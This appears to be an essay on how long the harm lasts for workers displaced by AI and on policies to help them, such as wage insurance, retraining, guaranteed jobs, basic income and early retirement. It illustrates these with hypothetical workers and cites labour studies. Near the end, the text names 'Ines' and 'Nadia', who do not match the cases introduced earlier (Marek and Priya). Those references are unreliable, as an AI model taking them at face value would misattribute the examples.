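Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt to job loss. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical work, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for this capacity. On this evidence, many of the workers AI threatens would cope with losing their jobs, but a smaller group would not.

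That may be too hopeful about the 26.5 million. The score is higher for workers whose skills resemble those used in other occupations, with more weight on occupations officially projected to grow by 2034. It doesn't account for whether AI can also do those jobs. A web developer's skills carry over to other computer work, much of which is also exposed. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the score could mislead if AI makes the same skills redundant in many occupations. The worsening job search that Ahn and Carollo found among highly exposed workers may be an early sign of this. Savings are a more dependable part of the score, since workers can live on them while looking for a job, whatever AI can do.

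### Towns that recovered without their workers

Losses also last longer when many fall on one place at once. American regions that made goods such as furniture and clothing lost many factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. The shock had levelled off by 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that employment rates and income per person in the affected areas were still depressed in 2019. Even with a generous allowance for the benefit of cheaper goods, they calculate that average real income fell outright in a substantial share of local areas. The decline of coal mining followed a similar pattern.

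*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used national employment records to follow both the workers and the places. After 2010, the affected areas more than regained the jobs they had lost. But the new jobs were mostly in low-paying services such as shops, schools and clinics, and they went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants who had not worked in those areas before. The former factory workers never fully recovered their earnings. They were also less likely than others to move away, so they grew older in places where total employment had recovered.

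That finding undermines the common practice of using employment levels to judge whether a region has adjusted. A town can return to its old employment level while most of the people who lost jobs there are still worse off.

AI may do less of this kind of damage, because exposed office jobs exist almost everywhere. Manning and Aguirre found that in nine tenths of 927 urban areas, between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers were in highly exposed, poorly adaptable occupations. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, were in college towns and state capitals. Brookings finds this perhaps encouraging, since a displaced clerk may still find other work nearby. But if an occupation shrinks everywhere, workers can't move to a region that is still hiring, as a furniture maker could at least try to do. And a town whose main employer is an insurance office could still lose a large share of its jobs.

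### Where the argument is weakest

Measured job displacement from AI is still small, and Brookings notes that the mix of occupations has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after computers and the internet became commercially available. Guy Berger, who writes about the labour market, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he expects a long series of occupational upheavals at different times, some rapid, with falling pay for those affected.

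This is a good objection to claims about how many people AI will harm, but a weaker one to claims about how long the harm lasts for those affected. If AI displaces few people but most of them struggle to find comparable work, the total harm will be small even though the harm to each of them is lasting.

Faster growth could also help many displaced workers find new jobs. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, argues that creating 5% more jobs each year would absorb everyone AI displaces, according to the Miami Herald. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade, which matches the bank's estimate of how many workers AI could displace. Goldman Sachs also notes that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

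But those figures count jobs, and the history of Chinese imports shows that new jobs can go to people other than those who lost work. Growth may not make up for the losses from a fast transition either. In Levy Yeyati's model, the fast transition is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, and scenarios based on OECD estimates range from 4.1% to 9.4%. Even if the gain is large enough, it may not go to the displaced workers. Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by 0.6 percentage points if AI displaces 6% to 7% of workers over ten years, and by much more if the losses come early.

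The old findings might not apply if joblessness became so common that people stopped being ashamed of it. Chan and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they expect norms to change slowly, and to stay much as they are if AI displaces some occupations and spares others. The evidence is also mixed on whether high unemployment makes joblessness easier to bear, and weaker shame would not remove the other harms. Chan and colleagues note that the Danish study of plant closures found more extra deaths where local unemployment was high.

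Findings may also carry over poorly between countries. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, and savings protected only the Americans. That conflicts with the meta-analysis in which unemployment lowered Europeans' well-being more than Americans'. Nobody has reconciled the two, so it isn't clear whether German results should be adjusted up or down for Americans.

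When AI leaves people out of work for a long time, poor, or moving from one failing occupation to another, there is no good reason to expect them to recover faster than earlier workers did. It is much less certain how many people will end up in that position. That depends heavily on how fast employers adopt AI and whether they resume hiring.

### A claims handler of 54 in a small town

Helen, a hypothetical claims handler, spent thirty years at an insurer that employed much of her town. She was 54 when an AI system replaced her department.

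Helen will probably get over the shock of her dismissal within a couple of years. If she finds steady work, most of the harm from being unemployed should fade too, but such work is hard to find at her age. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff, while the gap was close to zero for those under 50. In the survey that Levy Yeyati used, about 6% of displaced workers aged 35 to 54 had left the labour force, compared with 18% of those aged 55 to 67, the group Helen is about to join.

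Her drop in pay is the loss most likely to last. She has long service, skills that few other employers need, and little choice of jobs nearby, and researchers have linked each of these to larger losses. She has only about ten working years left, so her total loss will be smaller than a 35-year-old's, but she has less time to recover any of it.

A worker who loses her job to AI and never finds another will probably stay less satisfied until she is old enough to call herself retired. In a European study that Chan and colleagues describe, depression among unemployed people fell by 23% once they passed their country's early retirement age, though their incomes hardly changed. Savings would also help her, since older Americans with below-median wealth had lasting symptoms of depression after losing a job.

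Of the five cases here, Helen's is the most likely to involve lasting harm. The prediction about her pay is fairly safe because tax records from several countries support it. The prediction about her well-being depends on whether she finds a job, which nobody can tell from averages.

### A freelance translator

Marek translates contracts and manuals, and his clients have been leaving one at a time. He didn't lose his job on any one date, and he has no employer to claim redundancy pay from. He may never count as unemployed, because he still works a few hours a week.

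The lasting harm to his satisfaction depends mostly on where his income settles. If it settles somewhat lower but well above the poverty line, the harm will probably be small, whether or not he fully adapts to the loss. If it keeps falling, he has no chance to adjust. If it falls below the poverty line, the German evidence gives no reason to expect the harm to ease.

Translators are among the most exposed workers in Manning and Aguirre's list and have a low capacity to adapt, partly because much of what they know is specific to one occupation. Those who know about contracts may recover from the loss of their craft if they can turn that knowledge into a role that clients recognise, as some have.

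All this is much less certain than in Helen's case. Panel studies include few freelancers whose trade disappeared, and their occupation scores are a poor guide to one man's savings or his partner's income. Only the harm from poverty, if he falls into it, rests on strong evidence.

### A graduate nobody hired

Jonas has the widest range of possible outcomes. If he soon finds steady work in another field, the recession studies suggest that most of his pay gap will close within about ten years, and perhaps within three. Lower pay at 22 will probably have little effect on his life satisfaction.

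A long spell without work would be more serious. Chan and colleagues note that the lasting psychological harm of unemployment may be particularly severe for people who are unemployed when young. Job searches have lengthened most for young people in occupations exposed to AI, though unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly by summer 2026.

The career he wanted may be gone even if his income recovers, and studies of pay can't show whether losing it will still matter to him in twenty years. He will probably recover financially if other employers want him, but this is less certain if junior jobs disappear across most of the fields open to graduates.

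### A programmer who no longer programs

Priya still has her job and her salary, but an AI agent now writes the code and she checks it. Her situation may be the most common of the five. Ahn and Carollo found that workers in exposed occupations have changed what they do within the same job more often since large language models arrived, and Berger expects more disruption within roles than between them.

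A software developer will probably get used to the new AI tools. If she still decides how the software should work, she may come to see that as her craft. If she only approves what the AI agent produces, she is more likely to feel the loss, and nobody knows how long that feeling will last.

Insecurity is more likely to cause lasting harm. If she spends ten years expecting the next system to replace her, the German health data suggest that she won't get used to it and that some of the harm will remain after the worry ends. She probably has better skills and more savings than Helen, which would help if she lost the job. The forecast about insecurity has better support than any forecast about her craft, which would be close to a guess, but the evidence comes from fears that had little to do with AI.

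### A quick move to similar pay

Omar lost his job to the same claims system as Helen, but he was 38, lived in a large city and had an offer within five weeks. His new job, investigating insurance fraud, has similar pay and standing.

A worker who loses a job to AI but soon finds another should recover from most of the loss. Such a worker is unemployed too briefly to lose much life satisfaction, and people in Britain and the United States who kept their new jobs returned to their old level of satisfaction or close to it. The worker may still have a lasting loss of earnings if the old job would have brought raises, but many displaced Americans do worse.

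This is the safest of the five forecasts, if the job lasts. But an insurer might also hand fraud investigation to an AI system. Omar would then be looking for work again, a few years older and perhaps with fewer employers to apply to.

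## What this implies for transition policy

Helen, the 54-year-old claims handler, could lose her income, future raises, working day and standing in the town all at once, and no single measure makes up for all of these. Unemployment benefit replaces some of her income but doesn't fill her working day. A guaranteed job does, but it may pay only the minimum wage. It therefore makes sense to judge each measure by the loss it addresses.

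Nearly all the evaluations cover people who lost work for reasons other than AI, such as foreign competition, or who had been jobless for years. Only the retraining research sorts workers by AI exposure, and it can't show which of them lost a job to AI.

### Money against poverty

The case for giving people money is strongest for poverty, because Germans who became poor showed little sign of getting used to it. Unemployment benefit is usually the first protection against it. In Austria, the benefit is generally 55% of previous take-home pay, with supplements for dependants (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025, *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). It normally lasts 20 weeks, or up to 52 for people over 50 with long work records. After that, the state pays means-tested assistance with no time limit.

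A benefit that replaces 55% of take-home pay can be generous by international standards and still leave an ordinary earner poor. Someone who lives alone, has no other income and used to take home the median falls below the poverty line, set at 60% of the median, as soon as the benefit starts. To stay above the line, that person would have needed to take home at least about 9% more than the median (0.55 × 1.09 ≈ 0.60).

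There is less evidence that benefits protect health. Ahammer and colleagues cite research in which longer entitlement to benefits improved women's mental health. In Pennsylvania, mortality rose most among displaced men who lost the most earnings, so replacing earnings should save some lives. But suicides rose among Danish workers after plant closures despite generous benefits, so money doesn't prevent all deaths that follow job loss.

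The usual objection to unemployment benefits is that they lengthen unemployment, which does harm of its own. Defenders reply that people who can afford to search longer find better jobs. Studies, mostly European, are split on whether they do.

Cash transfers go further, because people keep them whether or not they work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. Those who received it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market and worked one to two hours a week less. For each dollar they received, their household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Their jobs did not improve, although the money let them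 be choosier.

Recipients adapted to the gain. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but by the second they were back at the control group's level, although the payments continued. This fits poorly with the view that people never get used to poverty, since leaving poverty should then have made them lastingly happier. The gain may have faded because recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived. Their ratings of their own finances rose and fell in the same way.

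A German trial with better results, described in *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, reports almost no effect on employment. A small shift to part-time work cost the state about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and contributions, or 7.5% of the payment. Recipients' mental health, sense of purpose and life satisfaction improved considerably, and a substantial part of the gain remained after the payments ended.

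Kasy, who helped to run the German trial, and Lehner think larger and more predictable payments explain the difference, because such payments let people change their lives. But the German recipients were also less disadvantaged than the American ones, and neither trial selected people who had just lost a job. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised American trials. Only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, so the average depends heavily on small ones.

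### Topping up pay in a worse job

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when their new job pays less than the old one. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studies the American version, part of a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to international trade. Younger workers in the programme get training and longer unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over can instead choose a top-up of as much as half the difference in pay, for up to two years. The study therefore compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, using a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

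Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four. Not counting the top-up, they earned over $18,000 more over the four years than workers who were slightly too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. They earned more mostly because they went back to work about three months sooner. The government's savings on benefits and extra tax revenue together exceeded what it spent on the top-ups.

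These estimates are corrected for disability insurance, which also becomes easier to get at 50 and draws some people out of work. To make the correction, the researchers subtracted the age gap they found among workers whose applications to the trade programme the Labor Department had rejected. In a chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, the line for that group falls to about −$14,000 by the end of the fourth year. Much of the $18,000 therefore seems to depend on the rejected applicants being a fair comparison. The researchers give evidence that the comparison is fair, including similar results for both groups at 55, when only the disability rules change.

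Wage insurance does more to reduce time out of work than to make up for a lasting loss of earnings. Suppose Ruth qualified and her pay fell from 30,000 to 24,000. She would receive 3,000 a year for two years. If the pay cut lasted twenty years, she would lose about 78,000 in today's money, and the insurance would cover about 8% of that loss.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower wages, which is some evidence against some critics' worry that a top-up steers people into bad jobs. But their data don't show whether the jobs had lower standing, a loss people may not get used to. Eligible workers were also no more likely to change industries, though supporters had hoped they would be.

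Similar schemes in Canada and Germany achieved little. Canada paid 75% of the difference but required a full-time job within 26 weeks, which many people couldn't find. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did. The American results may not hold on a larger scale, because if every displaced worker had a top-up, many would be competing for the same vacancies.

### Retraining

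Retraining is the obvious response when workers suffer lasting losses because employers no longer want their skills. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the trade programme using data from Virginia, suggested that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

The most relevant evidence for AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1.6 million spells of training under the main federal workforce programme from 2012 to 2023 and compared the trainees with people who had received only job-search help. The most common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to a Harvard Gazette interview (2025).

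Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report in a revised version of the study that trainees from occupations exposed to AI gained about $1,000 a quarter from training before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less of it came from courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

That is encouraging, but it may not last. People weren't randomly assigned to training, so the trainees may have been more determined or better placed than those who only looked for work. The best years in the data were also years of unusually fast pay growth. And if the gain comes from leaving exposed work, it depends on how many other jobs there are. When many people retrain for the same few occupations, pay there falls, as in Levy Yeyati's model of the queue. A clerk who retrains as a medical assistant in 2023 may therefore do better than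 one who does so in 2028, after thousands of others.

Training programmes for jobs in one industry have a better record than most. In their review of earlier research, Kasy and Lehner rate both these programmes and job search help as somewhat effective. The training's success depends on choosing the right industry, which is harder when AI may change the work within a few years. Training also benefits older workers less because they have fewer years left to use it, so for Helen a course would be a poor substitute for a job.

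### Guaranteed jobs

In the early 1930s, Jahoda and two colleagues studied mass unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. In October 2020 the regional employment service began to offer a job in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, to everyone who had been out of work for at least a year. At first, people who had been out of work for nine months also qualified. Most participants worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after gardens and helped elderly residents, and others took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. They earned at least the minimum wage for the work, and nobody who received an offer after the preparatory course turned it down.

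Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could test it, and they report the results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They sorted the first 62 people into similar pairs and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021 one group had started and the other was still waiting. The table gives each group's average scores at that point, from 0 to 1, where higher is always better, and the chance of a gap at least that large if the programme had no effect.

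| Outcome | Programme job available | Still waiting | Chance of such a gap without an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from money worries | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Feeling recognised by others | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structured time | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
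| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |

The well-being gap is large, at about one and a half points on a ten-point scale, and the effect on someone who took a job was probably larger. But only about 40 people answered. The figures support the conclusion that people had fewer money worries, felt more recognised and were more satisfied. They don't establish the large improvements in structured time and shared purpose that the brief from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity credits to the programme. In a comparison with jobless people in similar towns a year later, the gains in the latent functions of work had largely lasted.

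The gain in income is less certain. The 2021 survey found a gain of €392 a month, but it compared two groups of only 19 people. In 2022, the gain relative to unemployed people in other towns was about €136. AMS Niederösterreich (2026), the employment service's final report, uses official records and estimates the gain at €102 a month over the whole programme and €228 in its second half. That implies almost no gain in the first half, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.

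The programme cost the public €237 per person a month more than ordinary benefits and services would have. The extra cost fell from €443 in the first 21 months to €41 in the last 21. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the accepted journal version, gives the same overall figures for cost and income, which replace an earlier conclusion that participants' extra income matched the whole cost. Society therefore paid about €135 per person a month for things other than income, such as recognition and a reason to leave the house. Kasy and Lehner leave open whether these are worth that much, which is a value judgement.

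The main objection to guaranteed jobs is that people get stuck in them. Over three and a half years, eligible people in Marienthal worked 555 more days than similar people elsewhere, but only 38 of those days were in unsubsidised jobs or self-employment. Another worry is that public jobs replace private ones. Kasy and Lehner would expect short-term unemployment to rise if that happened, but they found no rise. Their test could have detected complete replacement but might have missed a smaller effect.

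A much larger Austrian programme was more successful at getting people back into regular work. Aktion 20.000 offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years in a fully subsidised job, mostly in public services and charities. Ahammer and colleagues compared people on either side of the age limit. Four years after the start, and at least two years after the subsidies had ended, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to have a regular job. About half of those who moved into unsubsidised work stayed with the same employer. By then, extra tax and saved benefits had recovered about 68% of the cost. Subsidised jobs that lasted more than 16 months worked no better than shorter ones.

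The results suggest that the kind of workplace matters. Ahammer and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who took subsidised jobs in regular workplaces did well afterwards, while those who cleared snow or picked up litter in specially created jobs went back to unemployment. Aktion 20.000 helped manual workers more than office workers, which is discouraging for AI transition policy. It also had no measurable effect on health care use in the first 17 months. A new government stopped admitting people after six months, which shows that a guarantee offers little security if the next minister can withdraw it.

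### Shorter hours instead of layoffs

Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. If ten claims handlers have only enough work for six, each works three days a week instead of five. Nobody loses a job, a team or an occupation, so in principle this prevents more of the losses described in earlier sections than any payment after a layoff could.

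The pandemic is the best-known case. Hours worked fell exceptionally far, but European governments used short-time work on a huge scale, and AMS Niederösterreich credits it with preventing lasting mass unemployment. Those hours came back when the lockdowns ended. But if an AI system has permanently taken over 40% of the claims, the subsidy would pay the ten handlers to wait for work that isn't returning, and keep them in a shrinking occupation while they got older and jobs elsewhere went to other people.

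A short spell could still be useful. Some employers may be cutting back because they don't yet know what AI can do, and they may want their staff back in a year. Even where the work has gone, the handlers could use their two free days to train or apply elsewhere while still employed. This would give them the kind of notice that helped young women avoid the telephone exchanges in the 1920s. No evaluation cited here tests this use of a short spell, so the argument rests on what is known about job loss.

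### Retirement by choice

Early retirement gives displaced people a role that others accept. It can suit older workers who have little chance of another job, like the long-term unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they retired. But they must want to stop working, since people who feel forced out fare much like the unemployed.

Whether retirement is a choice depends on the alternative. Suppose the insurer offers a 61-year-old claims handler a pension, and she takes it. She has chosen to retire if she could have transferred to another department instead, but she was pushed out if the alternative was dismissal. Kasy and Lehner make a similar argument about welfare in general. If people are good judges of their own interests, adding an option can only help them, while attaching conditions to a benefit can only make them worse off than receiving it unconditionally.

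Aktion 20.000 shows that some people who retire early would have preferred to work. Participants, who were about 55 on average at the start, became less likely to retire early once they had a job, and their spouses also retired later. Without the job offer, some of them would have looked like contented early retirees in the official figures.

Early retirement is also hard to reverse, and it is expensive because the state pays a pension for more years and loses the tax on the person's earnings. In a separate study summarised by AMS Niederösterreich, Hannah Quinz and Jörg Flecker of the University of Vienna interviewed people in the Marienthal programme and found three groups. Some were grateful for steady work, some wanted to move on to an ordinary job, and some had given up on finding an ordinary job and saw the guaranteed one as fulfilling and as a bridge to retirement. A pension at 55 would,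 at best, suit only the last group.

### A first job for people nobody hires

Jonas, the graduate whom the insurer no longer trains, can't claim benefits for a job he never had, and wage insurance can't help him because he has no old wage to compare with a new one. He needs an employer to take him on, and a wage subsidy lowers the cost of doing so. In Marienthal, the employment service paid all the labour costs of participants in ordinary firms for three months and 66% for the next nine. On a trainee salary of 30,000, the same subsidy would cover 22,350 in the first year, leaving the insurer to pay 7,650.

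If an AI system does a trainee's work for 27,000, the insurer would hire Jonas for the subsidized year. In the second year he costs 30,000 again, so the insurer keeps him only if he has learned enough to make his work worth at least 3,000 a year more than the system's. The subsidy works if he can learn that much in a year. If AI does the same work for 3,000, his work has to be worth 27,000 more, and a one-year subsidy probably just postpones his problem.

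The evidence on job programmes for other groups is moderately favourable. Ahammer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which subsidised jobs in private firms had modest effects at first and better ones later, while subsidised public jobs did relatively little at any stage. Kasy and Lehner cite trials in which employment programmes improved the well-being of disadvantaged young people. College graduates who can't get into an office career may respond differently.

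Subsidies for beginners also go to employers who would have hired them anyway, and employers may prefer a subsidised beginner to an unsubsidised worker a few years older. Apprenticeships have an additional risk, because they commit a young person to one occupation for several years. From past evidence, that risk seems bearable. German apprentices whose firms let them go had caught up after about five years, but their occupations still existed. An apprenticeship that moves people between several kinds of work would be safer now.

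### Proposals for AI in 2026

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* in November 2026. The paper accepts that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate or how quickly, but argues that this does not excuse failing to pass measures that can help workers today.

Critics can answer that much of the money would go to people who don't need it. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) estimates that 45% of workers displaced in 1997–1998 ended up earning more than they would have if they had kept their jobs, though the average displaced worker earned 13% less. Those layoffs happened during a boom, and the estimate assumes that without the layoff each person would have kept the same place in the earnings ranking. Manning and Aguirre find that about seven in ten workers in the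 jobs most exposed to AI have above-average capacity to cope with losing them.

Both sides have a point, and policies can be designed to meet much of the objection. Wage insurance pays nothing to a worker who finds a better-paid job, because there is no lost income to make up. A job guarantee that starts after nine or twelve months costs nothing for someone who is back at work in five weeks, as Omar was. If AI displaces few people, these measures stay cheap, and no one has to predict that correctly in advance. Retraining people before they lose their jobs requires a forecast, and a wrong one wastes their time as well as public money.

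Limiting help to people who can prove that AI took their job would be a mistake. The American programme for workers displaced by trade has a similar rule, which requires the Labor Department to certify that they lost their jobs because of trade. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, could study the programme's effects only because cases went more or less at random to different investigators. Two similar workers could get different answers depending on who handled their case. The cause is harder still to establish with AI, since even economists with payroll records for millions of people can't say how many jobs it has eliminated.

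Kasy and Lehner (2026) propose combining a basic income for everyone with guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed. The income would give people security, and the jobs would give them things cash doesn't, such as recognition and regular activity. Kasy and Lehner have evaluated pilots of both, so they know the evidence well but are hardly neutral. In 2023 the European Commission set aside €23 million for further job guarantee pilots after a presentation of the Marienthal results, and the European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of such projects. These decisions concerned long-term unemployment in general, not AI.

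### Compensating a loss or preventing it

Compensation works for losses that are mostly financial. If a worker's pay falls by a fifth and the state makes up the difference, little harm remains. Much of the harm from unemployment, however, doesn't come from lost income. Cash could keep an unemployed person out of poverty, which matters a great deal, but no plausible payment would make up for the rest of the harm.

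Preventing a loss has drawbacks. An employer or government has to act before anyone knows who would be harmed, so it also spends money on people who would have found something better. Prevention can keep workers in an occupation with no future, and it may delay gains from AI that would benefit others. Acting later is cheaper but lets the harm build up. For example, a man who waits nine months for a guaranteed job has already lost about three quarters of a point-year.

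A credible promise may avoid part of this dilemma. In Marienthal, people still in the preparatory course already rated their social status at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 among jobless people in comparable towns. That result is shaky, because only about a third of those approached in the comparison towns answered the survey. People unemployed for less than nine months also found work faster than in similar places, although they could have waited for the guarantee. If knowing that a job is available helps people before they need it, a guarantee might also ease the fears of someone like Nadia, who expects to lose her job, but nobody has tested this on employed people.

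The loss of a craft has no such remedy. None of these programmes would give Ines her translating back, and employers make the decisions that affect her most, about who does the work and who only approves it.

| Loss | Measure | What evaluations found | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling into poverty | Unemployment benefit, cash transfers | Well-being gain faded in the US trial, lasted in the German one | Cost, somewhat less work in the US |
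| Lower pay in a new job | Wage insurance | Over $18,000 more earned in four years, mostly from quicker return to work | Covers two years of a loss that can last twenty |
| Skills that employers no longer want | Retraining | About $3,000 more a quarter for AI-exposed trainees in 2022–2024 | Too many people may train for the same jobs |
| Long unemployment | Guaranteed or fully subsidised job | Higher well-being in Marienthal, 43 points more regular employment after Aktion 20.000 | Cost, and people may stay in subsidised work |
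| Losing a job in a temporary slump | Short-time work | Credited with preventing mass unemployment in the pandemic | Keeps people in occupations that are shrinking for good |
| Being forced out late in a career | Optional early retirement | Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied on retiring | Costly, and harmful if people don't want it |
| A career that never starts | Subsidised first job, apprenticeship | Moderate gains in other groups, untested for graduates shut out by AI | Pays employers for hiring they would have done anyway |
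| Fear of losing a job | Credible guarantee of a job or income | Possible benefit before the job starts, untested on employed people | A later government can withdraw it |
| Loss of a craft | Changes to how employers divide the work | No programme evaluated here addresses it | Hard for governments to prescribe |
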